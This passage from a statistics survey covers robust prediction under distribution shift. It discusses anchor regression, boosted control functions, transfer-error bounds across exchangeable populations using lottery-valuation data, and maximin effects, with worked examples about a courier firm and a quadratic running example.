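
The anchor guarantee fails badly in the running example. If the training inputs are divided into two environments, [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1], the line x − 1/6 has zero mean error in both, so anchor regression returns it for every γ of 1 or more. The identity then gives it a worst-case risk of 1/180 for shifts of any strength. The test population on [1,2] belongs to the set of shifts once γ reaches 17, but the line's true risk there is 241/180. Dividing the data into three equal environments captures some of the curvature, but the computed worst case for this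 shift rises only to 0.043, about a thirtieth of the true risk.

Christiansen and colleagues warn that anchor regression extends to non-linear settings only under strong assumptions, because their impossibility results for unseen advertising budgets and for inputs outside the training support still apply.

*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) shows by example that a flexible rule can also fail inside the support. Let U and V be independent noises, uniform between −1 and 1, with X = Z + V and Y = V + U. The input X has no causal effect on Y, so the causal function always predicts 0 and has risk 2/3. If training contains only the environments Z = −1 and Z = 1, the sign of X reveals the environment. A rule can then recover V exactly by subtracting 1 from positive inputs and adding 1 to negative ones. Its error is U in both environments, so its risk is only 1/3.

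When Z = 0, all inputs lie inside the training range, but the rule still adds or subtracts 1, so its risk is 4/3, twice that of the causal function. Including this environment in training might not reveal the problem. The wrong additions and subtractions cancel on average, so the mean error is zero in all three environments, and a penalty on mean errors would be zero too. If a sixth of the training data came from Z = 0, the rule's training risk would be 1/2, still lower than the causal function's.

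Gnecco and colleagues avoid this failure by reconstructing the noise in the inputs. They assume

$$X = MZ + V, \qquad Y = f(X) + U,$$

where f may be non-linear, Z is an outside variable that the analyst records only in training, and U and V can depend on each other. They estimate a prediction rule, the boosted control function, as follows.

1. Regress X on Z to estimate M, and subtract MZ from X to obtain V.
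2. Regress Y on X and V together, as a sum of one function of X and another of V. The second function captures the average effect of the hidden causes.
3. Find the combinations of inputs that Z doesn't move.
4. Predict the function of V from those combinations alone, and add this prediction to the function of X.

Suppose X₁ = Z + V₁, X₂ = Z + V₂ and Y = X₁ + V₁, where Z, V₁ and V₂ are independent and have variance 1 in training. The difference X₁ − X₂ doesn't depend on Z, and half of it is the best estimate of V₁ that is unaffected by shifts in Z. The boosted control function is therefore X₁ + (X₁ − X₂)/2 = 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂. Step 2 could split the sum in other ways, so the training data don't determine the causal function X₁, but every split leads to the same final rule.

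| Rule | Risk at Var(Z) = 1 | Risk at Var(Z) = 9 | Risk at Var(Z) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.33 | 1.22 | 11.3 |
| Causal function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boosted control function | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a shift, the boosted control function has a risk 0.17 higher than least squares, but its risk is lower once the variance of Z exceeds 2.5. In this example, it always has lower risk than the causal function because it uses stable information about the hidden cause.

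Gnecco and colleagues prove that the rule has the lowest worst-case risk if shifts in Z can be arbitrarily strong and, for example, the noises are Gaussian. The theorem also requires enough variation in the training data to identify the rule, and a way to determine f wherever the test inputs fall. The effect of Z on the inputs must be linear, or linear in known functions of Z, so the method assumes linearity in the model for the inputs instead of the model for the output.

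In simulations with ten inputs, five outside variables and 1,000 training records, f was a decision tree. The test shifts were up to ten times as large as those in training. The error of the estimated boosted control function hardly changed as the shifts grew. Standard random forests did much worse under strong shifts, especially when Z could move the inputs in many directions.

Sola and colleagues allow more nonlinearity but assume instead that some unknown transformation of the inputs makes the whole system linear with additive shifts. They train an autoencoder (a pair of neural networks that compresses the inputs and reconstructs them) so that the compressed variables are roughly Gaussian in each environment, then apply DRIG to those variables. They only need to recover the transformation up to shifting, stretching and mixing its components, because a linear rule can undo these changes.

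The resulting rule has the lowest worst-case risk among all functions with finite average squares, not just linear ones, if the noise and the shifts are Gaussian or otherwise elliptical and the average effect of a shift on the output passes only through the transformed inputs. In the running example, transforming x to x² would make the problem linear and remove the error on [1,2]. But the autoencoder never uses the outputs, so the choice of transformation has to come from assumptions about the input distribution, and a uniform distribution on [0,1] gives no reason to prefer x² to x.

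Sola and colleagues used single-cell data to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, with 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells each. They tested the rule on interventions on other genes. It generally had lower errors than a standard neural network, particularly for larger γ, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10. In simulations, skewed shifts that violated the elliptical assumption didn't noticeably harm its performance, but the theorem still doesn't cover such shifts.

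Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical test of these ideas in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure up to 8 hours ahead and acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, along with two related blood values. They reserved for testing the three databases that differed most from the others, including one from a children's hospital. They compared ordinary methods with linear anchor regression and with anchor boosting, which fits decision trees to the same penalised objective.

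The anchor penalty improved predictions in new databases, most clearly in the least similar ones, even though the environments probably violated some of the assumptions. The linear theorem doesn't apply to the boosted trees, whose predictions stay constant outside the training range, so the evidence for them is empirical. Londschien and colleagues also found that the best use of the external data depends on how many local patients are available. With very few, a hospital should use the external model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients, and with enough, it can ignore the external data.

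## Can past shifts stand in for a model of future ones, and do simple models transfer better?

Londschien, Burger and colleagues judged their intensive-care methods by their errors on databases held out of training. An analyst with data from many populations can hold out each one in turn and use the errors to bound the error in the next population. If past and future populations are exchangeable, this bound holds without a formula for f*, a causal model or a limit on the size of a shift.

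### Populations as the sample

Suppose the courier firm delivers in 20 cities and is about to open in another. Ordinary conformal prediction needs exchangeable deliveries, which the firm doesn't have if the new city differs from the old ones. But the firm may be willing to treat the cities themselves as exchangeable, as if someone had drawn all 21 at random from a larger collection. The cities can then differ in any way, including in their distances and in how long a trip of a given length takes.

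*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines the transfer error as a rule's average loss in a population whose data were not used to fit it. The paper bounds this error when the training data come from one population.

1. Fit the rule on one population and compute its average loss in each of the others.
2. Repeat this with every population as the training population, which gives n(n − 1) errors for n populations.
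3. Take a high quantile τ of these errors, such as the 95th percentile, as the bound for a new population.

With r training populations instead of one, the method uses every possible set of r. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{new transfer error} \le \text{bound}) \;\ge\; \tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

The proof for r = 1 uses a table of the transfer errors between all n + 1 populations, including the new one. Because the populations are exchangeable, the new transfer error is equally likely to be any entry in this table. The firm sees a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the entries, and at least a share τ of those are at or below its bound. So at least a share τ(n − 1)/(n + 1) of all entries are at or below the bound.

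Under the formula, the guarantee gets stronger with more cities but doesn't depend on the number of deliveries per city, although more deliveries improve the fitted rules. If the firm uses the largest observed error as its bound (τ = 1), the formula requires 19 cities for 90% and 39 for 95%. A simpler argument shows that 10 and 20 are enough in this case. Once the firm has picked a training city, the errors in the other n − 1 cities and the new one are exchangeable, so the new error is the largest with probability at most 1/n. But the largest error can be enormous, and if the firm uses the 95th percentile instead, the formula requires 37 cities for a 90% guarantee.

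In the running example, let each population have inputs uniform on an interval of length 1, with y = x² everywhere. A line fitted on one interval and used on another starting a distance s away has risk 1/180 + s²/3 + s⁴. If ten past intervals start at points between 0 and 0.5, including both ends, the largest transfer risk is 0.151. This bounds the risk in an eleventh population with 90% probability, even if the analyst doesn't know that y = x². The impossibility results still apply to any particular population, since one starting at 5 would have a risk of several hundred. Exchangeability only makes it unlikely that the new population is such an outlier.

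The same idea gives prediction intervals. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) considers sets that cover a share 1 − α of the observations in a new population with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the firm fits its rule in one city and finds, in each of nine others, the half-width an interval needs to cover 90% of deliveries. An interval with the largest of these nine half-widths then covers at least 90% of deliveries in the next city with probability at least 90%.

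### Predicting how people value lotteries

Andrews and colleagues applied their method to 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 papers. Each observation consists of a lottery with two possible prizes and a subject's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the subject values as much as the lottery. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 observations.

They compared two economic models with two flexible methods. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for risk aversion. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. The flexible methods were random forests and kernel regression, which predicts mainly from training cases with similar inputs.

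When training and test data came from the same group, each flexible method had slightly lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. When the data came from different groups, the economic models had lower errors than the flexible methods. The table gives upper bounds that hold with 91% probability when the training data come from a single randomly chosen group.

| Method | Average error within a group, relative to the forest | Transfer error | Relative to the best method refitted on the new group | Relative to the same method refitted there |
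|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $16.41 | 2.14 | 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $15.99 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | $31.39 | 6.42 | 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | $33.62 | 5.33 | 5.29 |

Transfer errors are root-mean-square errors in dollars. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so the last two columns divide the transfer errors by errors that a method could achieve with data from the new group.

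The flexible methods did badly mainly in a minority of transfers. The forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35% of all pairs of groups, though rarely by much. In others, its error was many times that of prospect theory, and in one case almost 33 times.

Such extremes also limit the guarantee. Using the largest observed error raises the confidence level to 96%, but the bound for prospect theory rises from $16 to about $28,000, and the bound for the forest rises to about $42,500. Even 44 populations are few for protecting against rare failures.

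### Why did the flexible methods transfer worse?

Flexible methods can learn quirks of one group that don't carry over to another, but this overfitting probably isn't the main reason they transfer badly. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation on 30 groups from a single study, each from a different country. Twenty-nine of the groups valued the same 28 lotteries, and the other valued 24 of them. If national quirks were the main problem, the flexible methods should have transferred badly here too, but the range of transfer errors was nearly the same for all methods.

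They then divided the answers differently, treating each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate population. A method had to predict how people value one lottery from how they value another, and the economic models did much better. This suggests that the flexible methods have more trouble with new inputs than with new people.

Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An expected utility model can fit this value exactly, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. Suppose the same people assign a value of $11 to a second lottery, which pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise. The fitted utility model predicts about $10.90 for this lottery, while the tree still predicts $3.

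They also tried to predict the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's, using information about the lotteries but not about people's answers. The best constant prediction had a mean squared error of 2.57, and a random forest reduced it to 0.76. The most informative single variable was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries. The predicted ratio was 5.47 after training on one of the three groups where that prize didn't vary, and 1.43 otherwise.

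The economic models aren't necessarily much less flexible, either. Prospect theory has only four parameters, but it can approximate many ways of valuing two-prize lotteries. Its advantage seems to come from how it relates one lottery to another.

This evidence comes from one application, and economists developed these models specifically for such choices. The 44 groups are also not fully independent, since 30 come from one study. When Andrews and colleagues treated each paper as a population, the flexible methods still transferred worse, but the confidence level of the same upper bound fell to 82% because there were only 14 populations.

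### When the next population isn't a random draw

Exchangeability rules out trends over time and deliberate selection. If the courier firm opened first in the cities where deliveries were easiest, its past transfer errors may underestimate the error in the next city.

Andrews and colleagues therefore also allow the new population to come from a different distribution of populations. They assume that the probability of drawing any given population as the new one is between 1/Γ and Γ times the probability of drawing it as a past one. The bound is then the highest quantile under any reweighting of past populations that this limit allows, and the factor (n − r)/(n + 1) becomes (n − r)/(n + Γ²). With one training population, a 90% guarantee requires at least 46 populations for Γ = 2 and 91 for Γ = 3. In the lottery data, prospect theory had a lower bound than the forest for every Γ, at all quantiles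 from the median upwards.

Some assumption must connect the new population to the old ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) studies decisions that protect against every population within given transport distances of several sources. It finds that data from other populations do not help a frequentist analyst who knows nothing about how far those populations are from the target.

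### One linear rule for every mixture

An analyst who doesn't believe in random sampling may still believe that the new population will be some mixture of the old ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, look for the linear rule with the best guarantee over all such mixtures. They measure inputs and outputs as deviations from their averages and assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every population. Let M be the matrix of average products of the inputs, and let b_g be the coefficients of the best linear rule in population g. The variance that a rule with coefficients β explains there is

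$$V_g(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_g[Y^2]-\mathbb{E}_g[(Y-\beta'X)^2] = 2\beta'Mb_g-\beta'M\beta.$$

This is negative if the rule does worse than always predicting the average. The maximin effect is the β that maximises the smallest V_g. It equals a weighted average of the population-specific coefficients,

$$b^*=\sum_g w_g b_g,$$

with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make b*′Mb* as small as possible. Geometrically, b* is the point closest to zero among all mixtures of the b_g, with M defining the distance.

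Suppose delivery time depends on distance and parcel weight, both scaled to variance 1 and uncorrelated. The coefficients are (1, 3) in one city and (1, −1) in another. Adding 1/4 of the first city's coefficients to 3/4 of the second's gives the maximin effect, (1, 0), which keeps the distance effect that the cities share and drops the parcel-weight effect, which changes sign. The maximin effect explains a variance of 1 in both cities, while the simple average of the coefficients, (1, 1), explains 6 in the first city and −2 in the second.

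Because b* is the closest point to zero, moving from it towards any b_g can't reduce the distance to zero, so b*′Mb_g is at least b*′Mb*. The variance explained by b* is therefore at least b*′Mb* in every population, and in every mixture too, because a mixture's explained variance is an average over its populations. No rule can guarantee more, because in the mixture whose coefficients are b*, any other β explains less variance than b* by (β − b*)′M(β − b*).

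Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, estimate the maximin effect by fitting each population separately, then weighting the fits to make the average squared prediction as small as possible. They point out that adding another population leaves the effect unchanged or moves it closer to zero, so a few strange populations can't inflate it. If some mixture of the populations' coefficients is zero, the effect is zero, and no linear rule can guarantee an improvement on predicting the average. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, add confidence regions that are valid in large samples.

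Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the euro-dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the last five minutes of 12 price series. Least squares fitted the early training period well but did much worse on later data, even with more than half a million training records for 60 coefficients. The maximin rule, with the training period divided into three blocks, performed more steadily and did about as well in testing as in training.

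If the n observed populations and a new one are exchangeable, the guarantee also extends beyond mixtures. With p inputs, at most p + 1 populations determine the maximin rule, and removing any other leaves it unchanged. The guaranteed explained variance can therefore fail in the new population only if that population is among those that would determine the rule fitted to all n + 1. Since the new population is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, this happens with probability at most (p + 1)/(n + 1). With ten inputs, 90% confidence takes 109 observed populations, each with enough records to determine its coefficients.

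### What if the line is wrong?

The maximin guarantee doesn't require f* to be linear. The formula for V_g holds as long as the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, and the errors of the best linear approximation are uncorrelated with them by construction.

In the running example, the best slopes are 1 on [0,1] and 3 on [1,2]. Subtracting each population's averages gives the inputs the same distribution in both, so the theorem applies, and the maximin slope is 1. To use this slope in a new population, the analyst has to know the average output there, which they can't estimate from unlabelled inputs.

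The maximin slope can be zero even when the relation between input and output doesn't change. If a third population had inputs on [−1,0], its best slope would be −1 and the maximin slope would be zero, although the output is x² in all three populations.

The answer also depends on which criterion the analyst uses to judge predictions. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) compare explained variance with excess risk and squared error in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The table shows the results of all three criteria for the intervals [0,1] and [1,2].

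| Quantity to protect in the worst case | Slope | Variance explained on [0,1] | Variance explained on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Excess risk | 2 | 0 | 8/12 |
| Squared error, with extra noise of variance 1/3 on [1,2] | 3 | −3/12 | 9/12 |

The squared-error criterion would also choose the slope 2 if not for the extra noise, which makes the noisier population determine the rule. Excess risk, which Agarwal and Zhang use, avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues show that minimising its worst case is computationally intractable for general restrictions on the mixtures. Explained variance avoids both problems, but it measures success against a fixed baseline, here the average output, and so favours cautious predictions.

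### Maximin rules for flexible models

Wang and colleagues extend the maximin effect to any learning method. Let f_g be the regression function in population g, and suppose that the new relation is a mixture of the old ones. The rule with the best guaranteed explained variance is again a weighted average,

$$\sum_g w_g f_g, \qquad w = \arg\min_w\, \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\Big(\sum_g w_g f_g(X)\Big)^2\Big].$$

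The analyst can estimate each f_g with a random forest or a neural network and compute the weights from unlabelled test inputs. The input distribution may now differ across populations. An analyst who expects a particular mixture can restrict the weights to values near it, which makes the rule less cautious.

However, the theorem uses the true f_g at the test inputs. If city A has no trips beyond 10 km and the new city does, the analyst must extrapolate A's curve before averaging it with the others, and the weights can't correct a bad extrapolation.

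Other recent methods change how the model is fitted. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) grows forests that minimise the largest risk over the training populations. In a simulation where both the inputs and the relation changed, such a forest came closer than magging to the rule with the lowest worst-case risk. Magging's guarantee for the largest risk requires that the inputs don't shift. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies the maximin principle to classifiers.

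### Is simplicity what helps?

The running example shows the same pattern as the lottery data. With plenty of training data on [0,1], a random forest predicts almost perfectly there, while the best line has a risk of 1/180. On [1,2] the forest keeps predicting about 1, so its risk is 2.53, compared with 1.34 for the line. But a quadratic, which is more flexible than the line, is exact on both intervals. And if the output stayed at 1 for all inputs above 1, the forest would be almost perfect on [1,2], while the line would have a risk of 0.19. A simple model therefore transfers better only if it extrapolates in a way that fits the new population.

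Evidence from option pricing also counts against a general preference for simple models. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a neural network on artificial data from an economic model, then adjusts it to real data. This network substantially outperformed both the economic model and networks trained on real data alone. The economic model apparently helped even though it was not accurate enough to use by itself. Anchor boosting in the intensive-care study is another flexible method that benefited from added structure.

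More varied training data can partly replace such structure. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups of subjects instead of one, the economic models still had the lower bounds, but the range of the forest's transfer errors shrank considerably. A firm with records from many cities can compute the transfer errors of a line and a forest between those cities before choosing which to use in the next city.
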